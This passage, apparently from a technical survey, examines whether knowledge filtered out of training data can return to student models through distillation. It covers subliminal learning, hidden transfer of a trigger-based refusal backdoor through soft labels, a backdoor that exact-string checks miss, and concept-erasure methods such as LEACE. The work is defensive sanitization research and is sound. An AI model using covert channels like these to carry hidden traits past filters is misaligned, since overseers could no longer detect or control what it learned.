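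The test is strict, though. If a student's top choice is correct for 95% of the tokens in a passage and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 50 in a row is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. A student could learn the facts in a passage, state them in other words and still count as having memorized nothing. The 706 passages were also unusually repetitive and easy to compress, so they are a poor stand-in for rare technical facts.

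The results for temperature also depend on the test. Borkar and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced exact memorization, whereas Jagielski and colleagues found that lower temperatures slightly weakened membership attacks. This is probably because exact recitation depends on the student's top choice at each token, while membership attacks can use small changes in less likely answers. So a developer shouldn't rely on temperature as a safeguard.

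In research on benchmark scores, *Data Laundering* (2024) raised the concern that a teacher trained on a benchmark's test questions could pass on the benefit to a student that had never seen them. Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight classification benchmarks in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*. Training a model directly on the test questions raised its accuracy a lot. Distilling from a teacher that had trained on them always produced a smaller gain, which was statistically significant on only two of the eight benchmarks. They conclude that distillation can be expected to remove most of the contamination.

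This is reassuring, but one exception matters for sanitization. Luo and colleagues took two benchmarks with little leakage and made the student's training examples progressively less like the test questions. The leakage became more significant as the difference grew. One plausible reason is that when the training examples resemble the test, the student learns most of the answers without a leak, so a leak adds little. Safety filtering deliberately makes the difference large, because it removes the text most like the hazardous questions.

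Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues report larger effects in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). They trained teachers on benchmark questions, then distilled them into students on 3,000 general questions unrelated to the benchmark, using the teacher's top 1,000 logits for each token. For the smallest student, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, they also tried a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark.

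| Science test | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.0% | 49.0% | 56.7% |

The GPQA result is closer to the case of a memorized secret, because that teacher had trained on the test questions. But the test has only 198 questions with four options each, so the difference between the two teachers is eight questions, at scores close to guessing. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so chance could explain the difference.

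The ARC difference is more convincing because that test is much larger. But that teacher had trained on a separate set of questions, so its student gained skill at this kind of test, not memorized answers. Two Gemma students, which already scored well on ARC, gained nothing from the same training. The Qwen result still matters for hazardous knowledge because masking individual answers would not stop a general skill from spreading through labels on other subjects. Students even made small gains from training on the teacher's lists of numbers.

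### Why the results differ

The GPT-2 experiment and the web-text experiment used very different conditions.

| | Random sequences | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Examples missing from the student's training | 20% to 80% of 6,000 | 706 of 1 million |
| Student's size | Same architecture as the teacher | About a ninth of the teacher's size |
| Temperature | 20 | 2 |
| Passes through the training data | 200 | 4 |
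| What counts as recovery | Choosing the right class out of 1,000 | Reproducing 50 tokens exactly |

In nearly every row, the conditions in the first column make leakage more likely. The random-label teacher also learned nothing during fine-tuning except the memorized classes, so all its probabilities depend on them. A language model's predictions depend mostly on grammar, common knowledge and the surrounding text. The effect of one memorized passage on its other predictions may be too small for a student to learn.

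If a developer stores 256 probabilities for each of a trillion tokens, the student trains on 256 trillion numbers, far more than a large teacher has weights, so the amount of data alone doesn't protect the removed knowledge. If the teacher were a linear model, this would easily be enough to solve for all its weights, because every weight would affect every prediction. In a deep network, some weights may affect the output only when the input resembles a particular passage, and the probabilities stored for other text can't reveal those weights. This may be why the 706 passages did not return, though no experiment has yet traced where the teacher stored them.

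Hazardous knowledge should therefore leak more easily the more the teacher uses it for other predictions. The catalogue number of a virus sample is close to a random label. The teacher rarely uses it elsewhere, so masking the few passages that require it might be enough. An understanding of how viruses adapt to new hosts is more like the digit 3. The teacher uses it to predict much ordinary virology text, and the labels on those harmless passages would help a student reconstruct that understanding.

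## Transfer through outputs unrelated to the removed knowledge

The student that recognized 3s without training on any images of them still had an entry for 3 in every soft label. Even if a developer removed that entry and every image of a digit, a student could still learn to classify digits through an effect called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

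The simplest demonstration uses a network with 13 outputs. Ten represent the digits, and three have no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher but trains on images of random noise. Its only target is the teacher's probabilities over the three extra outputs, so its digit outputs are never trained directly.

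*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) repeated the experiment with a student that classified 54.3% of test digits correctly, where guessing gives 10%. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reported an average accuracy of 55.3% over 100 runs, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%. No classifier would flag an image of noise, and all of these training targets would pass the lexical standard.

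### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them.

The core of the argument is short. Let $\delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ record how strongly each extra output responds to each weight. If the change is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by $J\delta$. One step of size $\eta$ on the squared difference then changes the student's weights by

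$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Suppose there are only two weights, and the teacher's training changed them by (1, 2). For one noise image, an extra output responds to the weights with strengths (3, 1), so the teacher's output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 higher than the student's. The student's step is proportional to 5 × (3, 1) = (15, 5), and its dot product with (1, 2) is 25. For another image, the strengths are (1, −1), the teacher's output is 1 lower, and the step is proportional to (−1, 1). This step moves the first weight in the opposite direction from the teacher's change and the second in the same direction, but the dot product is still positive, at −1 + 2 = 1. If the teacher's change was a small step that reduced its errors on digits, a student step with a positive dot product reduces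 the student's errors too.

A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so it can close the same gap in the extra outputs by changing its hidden layers in ways unrelated to the teacher's training.

The theorem covers a single step near the shared starting point, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it guarantees nothing about later steps. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout training, one for matching the extra outputs and one for classifying digits. The gradients were at least slightly aligned on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the researchers removed the shared part from each of the nearly 300 steps, accuracy on digits fell to 10.1% while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, so the small overlap had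 produced the whole effect by accumulating over training.

Chauhan and Shah tested which parts of the network this transfer depends on. All 13 outputs are computed from the same hidden layer through one output matrix. To match the three extra outputs, the student has to change its earlier layers until its hidden states resemble the teacher's. Its digit outputs can then classify digits from those states because they still have the weights that the teacher's digit outputs started with. Freezing the student's first layer cut accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, whereas freezing the output matrix cut it only to 38.2%. In separate runs, giving the two networks different output matrices cut accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%.

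Another of their results shows that outputs can contain information that a particular student fails to use. With a higher learning rate, the teacher's weights moved further from the starting point. The teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, and its extra outputs still held about 1.8 bits of information about which digit an image showed, almost as much as before. Yet the student did no better than guessing. Such outputs would fail the informational standard even though this student met the outcome standard, and a different student might be able to use them.

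*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified one-step case, the number of outputs limits how many independent features of the hidden layer the student can learn about. In Chauhan and Shah's network, accuracy levelled off at about 93% once there were half as many extra outputs as hidden units. Language models have between 6 and 32 times as many tokens in their vocabulary as numbers in a hidden state. If the result carries over to them, a developer could mask thousands of tokens without reducing how much the student can learn about the teacher's hidden states.

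### Preferences in language models

In the best-known version of the experiment, which uses sampled text, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on the numbers without the instruction, also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred when teacher and student shared a base model, but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

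Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the transfer through steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. An instruction such as "You love cats" has roughly the effect of adding one such vector. The vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A copy trained on those numbers learns a similar vector, because that is an effective way to reproduce them, and so also comes to favour cats. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's hidden states, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the vectors for these animals directly did not change the model's preferences either.

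This account also explains why transfer fails between models. A liking for cats is linked to particular numbers only by an accident of one model's weights, and another model would link it to different numbers.

A fixed vector can shift a preference but has little room for thousands of separate facts, which is some reassurance that hazardous knowledge won't transfer this way. The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

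### A new skill through masked labels

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the transfer of something closer to knowledge. They generated small neural networks with random weights, each of which turns four whole numbers into four others. These networks could not have been in any language model's earlier training data. For each network, they fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 input-output examples to create a teacher.

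The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions. The researchers discarded every passage that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. They also masked the soft labels, much as a developer would mask hazard-linked tokens. At each position, they took the teacher's top 32 tokens, deleted digits, number words, words such as "minus" and words from the task's prompt, and renormalized the rest. They trained the student, the original Qwen model, on these labels alone.

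The table gives the share of variation in the correct answers that each model's answers explain. A model that always gives the average answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The linear formula is a baseline that the researchers fitted directly to the task's examples.

| Random network | Linear formula | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
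| Third | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

All three students learned something about a function that did not appear in their training data. Only the third beat the linear formula, so the other two may have learned little more than a general trend. A steering vector tuned directly on the third task matched the third student on ordinary inputs, scoring 0.39. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector scored 0.11 and the student scored 0.29, so the student had learned more than this single vector could provide.

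Behavior also transferred through a much stricter mask. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students on number sequences, with labels that kept only the 29 tokens that can appear in such sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on the others. A hazard mask could not be this strict, because it has to keep enough tokens for usable language.

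The conditions favoured transfer. Teacher and student differed only by a short round of fine-tuning on the skill in question, so any difference between their probabilities came from that fine-tuning. The researchers also restricted LoRA to the attention layers, which developers would not normally do. When the researchers applied LoRA at the same rank to all the main layers, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1%.

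### Sampled text and soft labels compared

A developer could try to prevent such leaks by training the student on the teacher's text instead of its soft labels. This worked for the third random network, where a student trained on sampled text scored 0.00. The student did learn to answer with four numbers, which the original model had done on only 3 of 3,000 questions. However, text was enough to strengthen a skill that a student already had. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, and training a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

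Mansurov and colleagues compared text and soft labels directly in October 2026. Besides the teachers trained on science benchmarks, they trained teachers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. Each teacher taught one student of its own size and one smaller student. The table shows the average change across four students, in percentage points.

| Measure | Text, number lists | Soft labels, number lists | Text, general questions | Soft labels, general questions |
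|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond accuracy | +3.2 | +1.9 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | +2.4 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Refusals when the trigger appears | +0.4 | +4.3 | +0.4 | +56.8 |

Benchmark performance transferred about as well through text as through soft labels, but the backdoor transferred almost entirely through soft labels. A teacher that refuses only on a trigger will hardly ever refuse an ordinary question, but its soft labels can still show a slightly raised probability of a refusal at every position.

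The trigger in the table consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", which also occur in the general questions, so the students may have trained on parts of the trigger. With the made-up word "BadMagic" as the trigger, soft labels on the general questions still raised the refusal rate from at most 4% to between 11% and 42%. These labels were unmasked, and deleting the tokens that begin a refusal might have stopped much of the transfer. The students also worded their refusals differently from the teacher. A search for the teacher's exact sentence found no refusals, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the backdoor.

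The number lists are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because text from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA gave the smallest student more than half the gain. On ARC-Challenge, the student scored 8.9 points higher with text from the benchmark-trained teacher than with text from a clean one. This is puzzling because the student was smaller than its teacher, so the two could not have started from the same weights.

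A hazardous fact that a model uses only in rare contexts resembles a backdoor in this respect, which suggests that soft labels are more likely than generated text to transfer it. But Borkar and colleagues found that passages recited word for word transferred more through generated text.

Training on more text can partly make up for not having the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues also used a different teacher to pass on the French rule through sampled numbers. This took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as with soft labels, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17%.

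### Defences and what they require

Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of preferences to "divergence tokens", which occur at positions in the teacher's text where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, excluding these tokens from the student's training eliminates the effect. A developer removing hazardous knowledge could similarly compare the teacher with a filtered model and skip every position where the two models' top predictions differ.

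This would probably not be enough with soft labels, because two teachers can agree on the top choice and still differ slightly in all the other probabilities. The third random network passed to the student through soft labels but not through sampled text, so these small differences probably carried much of the signal.

Another approach is KL regularization, which penalizes the student when its predictions move away from those it made before distillation. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) propose liminal training, which applies this penalty mainly at the start of training. The penalty's weight stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. For students trained on number sequences, the method cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal from 3.0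 percentage points to 0.2. For students trained on worked answers to maths problems, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.85, and the students kept nearly all their improvement at maths. Penalties applied late in training worked less well.

Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training failed to prevent the transfer on the digit network. It slowed the transfer at first, but the student caught up as the penalty faded and reached 49% accuracy. The method also works by preserving the student's sensible predictions, and a student that starts from random weights has none.

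Rewording the data has mixed effects on transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing or shuffling the training data destroys the signal, but in many of Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments the preference persisted with paraphrased prompts.

If the developer knows which trait to block, training can limit how far the student moves in the direction of that trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures this movement with a fixed set of test prompts and adds a penalty only when the student leaves a narrow band. This cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. A single direction suits a persona, but hazardous knowledge consists of many facts and skills, so a developer would probably need to monitor a great many directions.

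Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, object that all earlier defences require knowing which trait is being transferred. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher, then look for a weight change common to all the resulting models. This works only if the trait is irrelevant to the tasks. A liking for owls meets that condition, but knowledge of virology does not, because it helps with biology far more than with history.

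A developer removing hazardous knowledge knows the topic and usually still has the deleted documents, so the method from Kitkana and Arora's experiment is a possible defence. At each step, the developer could compute the gradient that would teach the deleted documents and remove the part of the distillation gradient that overlaps with it. This would add considerable computation and also block some harmless biology, and nobody appears to have tried it on a language model.

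Starting the student from weights unrelated to the teacher's would be simpler. If that is impossible, using several teachers with different starting weights may help. In Chauhan and Shah's experiment, averaging the extra outputs of two such teachers cut the student's accuracy on digits from 64.3% to 34.8%, and averaging five cut it to 19.8%.

### Combining the logits of unrelated prompts

Other research examines whether a model's outputs in one context can be calculated from its outputs in others, with no student involved. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arrange a model's logits in a table. Each row represents an opening text, such as a prompt, and each column represents a possible continuation paired with a candidate next token. Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after the opening and the continuation.

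In every trained model they tested, this table was close to low-rank, which means that a weighted sum of other rows can approximate any row. If $L(h, f)$ is the vector of logits after opening $h$ and continuation $f$, then

$$L(h_{\text{target}}, f) \approx \sum_h v_h\, L(h, f)$$

with the same weights $v_h$ for every continuation. Suppose opening A has logits 2 and 0 in two columns, opening B has 0 and 1, and the target has 4 and 3. The target row is then twice A plus three times B. If A has 1 and B has −1 in a third column, the target's logit there should be 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −1, and nobody has to ask the model for it.

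Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text. They took openings made of randomly shuffled tokens and found weights for combining their rows to reproduce the row of a real prompt. Then they ran the model only on the nonsense openings, combined the logits using those weights, sampled a token, added it to every opening and repeated the process. The combined predictions were closer to the model's predictions for the real prompt than those of several baselines, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and the generated text clearly drew on the real prompt.

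At every step, the procedure queries the model on the continuation written so far, so it does not show that labels on harmless text determine the labels a developer deleted during sanitization. To produce the second half of a dangerous protocol, it would have to run the teacher on nonsense followed by the first half. A screened corpus has no usable labels for such text, because the classifier should flag the first half whatever comes before it. Golowich and colleagues also queried the model on the real prompt to find the weights, though they expect that another model could supply them.

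They also prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a low-rank model from its logits, but the algorithm chooses its own queries, whereas a student gets only the labels the developer saved. The low-rank approximation is also good only on average, so a rare fact that affects a few entries could fall entirely within the error. Still, the low-rank structure is evidence that logits in different contexts are not separate pieces of information that a developer can delete one at a time.

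### How far this applies to hazardous knowledge

In most of the language-model experiments, researchers gave the teacher a preference, persona or hidden rule just before distillation. Teacher and student were otherwise identical, so the teacher's labels differed from the student's own predictions only because of that trait. A teacher trained on unfiltered text differs from a new student in everything it knows, and biothreat knowledge is a small part of that difference. The random-network skill is the best evidence that something like knowledge can pass through masked labels, but the student in that experiment fell far short of its teacher.

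The effect usually weakens or disappears when the student and teacher start from different weights. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from a Qwen teacher that could count letters. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for a control, although direct training on the task raised it to 80.9%. A student that begins pretraining from random weights also starts from different weights than its teacher. It can still learn from labels on related text, as Hinton's student did from 2s and 8s, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to learn hazardous knowledge from labels on unrelated text such as poetry.

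The risk is greater when teacher and student descend from the same model. Suppose a developer filters a base model, fine-tunes one copy into a biology specialist that picks up hazardous knowledge, and then distils it and other specialists into another copy. Deleting every biology passage from the distillation data might not keep all of that knowledge out of the student, because the biology specialist's labels on mathematics and code could carry some of it. The developer could test for this by running a relearning attack on the student and on a control student distilled from clean specialists.

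## Erasing a concept from hidden states before the student matches them

Feature distillation needs a different kind of cleaning, because a hidden state has no entry for "Canberra" that a developer could set to zero. Its features are each spread across many numbers, and those numbers also contribute to other features. In concept erasure, developers instead look for directions in hidden-state space that express the hazardous concept, and remove the hidden state's component along them.

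### Concept directions and projection

Suppose a developer has labelled a sample of the teacher's hidden states as hazardous or harmless, and $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points along the concept's direction. Orthogonal projection removes that direction from a state $h$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the state extends along $v$, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

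The result depends on the choice of $v$. In this toy example, each state has two numbers. The second is 1 for formal text and −1 for informal text. The first is the second plus 1 if the passage is hazardous, and the second minus 1 if it is harmless. The four combinations of formal or informal and hazardous or harmless are equally common.

| Passage | Original state | Projected along the difference in averages | Projected along a probe's weights | LEACE |
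|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, formal | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Hazardous, informal | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Harmless, formal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Harmless, informal | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The hazardous states average (1, 0) and the harmless ones (−1, 0), so one candidate for $v$ is (1, 0). Projecting along it hides the hazard, but also deletes the information about formality in the first number. Another candidate is the weight vector of the best linear probe, which subtracts the second number from the first and so has weights along (1, −1). Projecting along this vector does not hide the hazard. The hazardous states then average (0.5, 0.5) and the harmless ones (−0.5, −0.5), so a new probe could still do better than chance.

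### How LEACE works

In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues derived an eraser that hides a concept from every linear predictor while changing the states as little as possible. The name stands for "least-squares concept erasure", and the formula is

$$r(h) = h - A^{+} P A\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state. The matrix $A$ whitens the states, or transforms them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P$ projects orthogonally onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept, and $A^{+}$ undoes the whitening. LEACE therefore finds the part of each state that varies with the concept, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it.

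For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s}\;s$$

where $s$ is the difference between the two groups' averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states. The fraction is a linear estimate of the concept. LEACE moves each state along the line between the averages until this estimate is the same for every state. In the example, it subtracts the probe's output, 1 or −1, from the first number. The state (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), so the first number keeps its record of formality. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for projection along the difference in averages.

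Erasure guarantees that no linear predictor can use the erased states to beat a constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual classification loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same average state. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average state. If all groups share the same average state, the predictor's average output is also the same for every group, and under a convex loss, varying its output around that average cannot lower the expected loss.

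An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, removes the directions it uses, and has to repeat this many times. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove parts of speech from BERT's hidden states, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common label. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions for the 18 labels. In another test, LEACE removed gender from BERT's hidden states for short biographies. A linear classifier could then tell men from women no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

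### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers linear predictors, but a student is a nonlinear network. Suppose the state contains two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each independently 1 or −1, and the concept is the sign of their product. The hazardous states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), so LEACE finds nothing to remove and returns every state unchanged. Yet a network with four hidden units can compute

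$$|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|$$

which is 2 for the hazardous states and −2 for the harmless ones.

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, used LEACE to remove all linear information about the class from sets of images, then trained classifiers on the erased data. Learning became harder for every architecture, but sometimes only slightly. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when learning is slower. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the area rose from 7.14 to 8.49 for a simple network but only from 5.09 to 5.20 for ConvNeXt V2, a more modern image model.

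Stronger erasure could make a concept easier to learn. Quirke and Belrose also derived a quadratic version, which gives all classes the same covariance matrix as well as the same average. It lowered the figure for ConvNeXt V2 to 1.67, far below its value on unedited images. The quadratic eraser applies a different transformation to each class, and the network learned to recognize the transformations. A developer who erased only flagged passages might create a similar problem, because the student could learn to tell edited states from unedited ones. LEACE avoids this if the developer applies the same formula to every state.

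Linear erasure can also fail when the hazard is correlated with a topic. Suppose a developer labels ten passages, and the first number in each passage's hidden state encodes the topic while the second encodes the hazard.

| Passage | Number of passages | Original state | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology, hazardous | 4 | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Microbiology, harmless | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) |
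| Other topic, hazardous | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Other topic, harmless | 4 | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) |

The hazardous and harmless passages now have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), as the guarantee requires. But anyone who knows that a passage is about microbiology can tell with certainty whether it is hazardous, because the first number is 0.7 in one case and 1.3 in the other. A student trains on the text as well as the states, so the topic will usually be available to it.

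He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable when the topic and the hazard are associated. Any eraser that hides the hazard from linear predictors both overall and within each topic must also remove the linear information about the topic. They found the same problem in 19,237 chest X-rays, where they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the information needed to diagnose a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who used only the erased states did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone.

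Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the difference within each topic but keeps the overall association. In the table, it would delete the second number and leave the first unchanged. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, while leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's level. TC-LEACE seems the better choice for sanitization, since a student should still recognize microbiology.

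Both erasers' guarantees are exact only for the states used to fit them. On new states, according to He and colleagues, the squared difference remaining between the groups' averages grows with the ratio of dimensions to labelled examples. For a teacher with 4,096-dimensional states, the developer would want many times 4,096 labelled states.

### Erasing the target or erasing inside the teacher

A developer can apply an eraser in two places. The simpler option is to edit only the copied target. The teacher runs as usual, and the developer takes its state at the matched layer, erases the concept and trains the student on the result:

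$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W h^{S} - r(h^{T}) \rVert^2$$

As before, $W$ projects the student's state into the teacher's space. The teacher continues from the original state, so its later layers and soft labels do not change. If the student also matches another layer, the developer has to fit another eraser for that layer.

The alternative is to erase the concept inside the teacher's forward pass, so that the next layer receives the edited state. This can also remove the concept from later layers and soft labels, but the teacher may reconstruct it. Suppose the developer erases the capital's identity from the state at "is" in "The capital of Australia is" after layer 10. The state at "Australia" may already encode Canberra. Attention lets each token draw on the states of earlier tokens, so layer 11 can copy that information back to "is".

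Erasing the concept at every token would block this route, but later layers could still recompute the answer from "capital" and "Australia". They might also use information that linear erasure missed. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the next layer could compute $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ and write their difference along a new direction in the state, where a linear probe could read it.

Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. They fit an eraser to the first layer, apply it, run the edited states through the next layer, fit an eraser there, and continue to the last. Fitting all the erasers separately on the original teacher may fail, because editing one layer changes the states that reach the next. Storing the states took up to 500 gigabytes in their experiments. A developer can recompute the states instead of storing them, but the computation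 then grows with the square of the number of layers.

They tested scrubbing by removing parts of speech from language models, and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased | Predicting from token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
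| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions had almost no effect, so the damage came from removing the concept. Pythia ended up worse than a predictor that ignores context, and its soft labels would have been useless for distillation. Erasing a narrower concept should do less damage, since almost every prediction depends on parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts, and hazardous knowledge would be one.

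### When the student also matches the logits

Erasing the hidden states achieves little if the student also trains on unedited soft labels. With the earlier numbers, the soft label still pushes up the student's logit for "Canberra" with a gradient of −0.45, regardless of the feature loss. The student computes its logits from its own last hidden state, so it has to represent the answer there to match the label.

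The two losses don't necessarily conflict. If the student matches an erased state at a middle layer, it can compute "Canberra" in a later one. The student can also keep information that the feature loss doesn't detect, because that loss applies only to the projected state $W h^S$. If $W$ gives almost no weight to one of the student's 2,048 dimensions, the student can store anything there with almost no effect on that loss. *MTA* (2026), a distillation method for language models, trains a projection matrix of this kind and compares only the directions of the vectors, so it doesn't constrain their lengths either.

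Soft labels also shape a student's features, even without a feature-matching loss. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) reports that models trained without a teacher used about 71 features per example, while students trained on soft labels used about 60, close to their teacher's 59. These counts suggest that a student picks up some of its teacher's internal organization from the outputs alone, though they don't prove that the features are the same.

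The biography experiment is a more direct warning. The classifier recognized men's and women's professions at different rates, and erasing gender cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the erased states, the gap rose to 0.158. The training labels still reflected the link between gender and profession, and the retrained classifier learned to use it in another way.

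Another approach is to penalize the student for using unwanted directions. Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) did this in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, for image classifiers that match their teacher's unedited logits. They assumed that a network relies on shortcuts, such as texture, early in training and drops many of them later. So they compared the finished teacher's states with those from an early checkpoint, found the four main directions of change, and penalized the student when its state extended too far along them. Their students outperformed ordinarily distilled students on 12 of 13 teacher–student pairs. In a diagnostic test, the cosine between the student's state and the shortcut direction was −0.36, compared with 0.00 after ordinary distillation.

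That combination works because the finished teacher's logits depend little on the shortcuts. The logits do express hazardous knowledge, however, so the student would have to represent that knowledge to match them. Raza and colleagues also apply the penalty after a trainable projector when the two networks differ in size, so a student could again keep the information in parts of its hidden states that the projector discards.

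Erasing a concept from the teacher's last hidden state and recomputing the logits from it may not remove the concept from the logits. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that predictions among three or more classes can reveal a concept completely, even when they come from linearly erased states. The recomputation itself would be easy to add, since DeepSeek's engineers already rebuild logits from saved states.

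Suppose, for example, that after erasure a state is a single number $x$, which is 0 for harmless passages and either 1 or −1, equally often, for hazardous ones. Both groups average 0, so the linear guarantee holds. Let the output layer give three tokens the logits $-2x$, 1 and $2x$. For a harmless passage the logits are 0, 1 and 0, so the middle token is the most probable. For a hazardous passage one of the outer tokens has a logit of 2 and is the most probable. The most probable token therefore always reveals whether the passage was hazardous. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, so it has many ways to leak the concept like this.

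### Training an image model towards projected features

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, combined projection with feature distillation to make image classifiers forget a class. They rely on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in a classifier's training. The hidden states for each class cluster around a single direction, and these directions spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two is −1/9. The method removes the direction of the forgotten class with

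$$P = I - \frac{w_u w_u^{\top}}{\lVert w_u \rVert^2}$$

where $w_u$ is the classifier's weight vector for that class. Because the directions barely overlap, each of the other nine keeps 99.4% of its length, and they remain evenly spaced.

Applying $P$ to the last hidden state makes the classifier stop recognizing the forgotten class but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A second version, POUR-D, therefore trains a copy of the network to produce the projected states, by minimizing $\lVert h^S - P h^T \rVert^2$ on images of that class.

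| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes | Similarity to the retrained model on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 94.5% | 0.26 |
| POUR-D | 0.4% | 92.9% | 0.31 |
| Original fine-tuned on the other classes | 0.0% | 94.0% | 0.63 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 94.7% | 1.00 |

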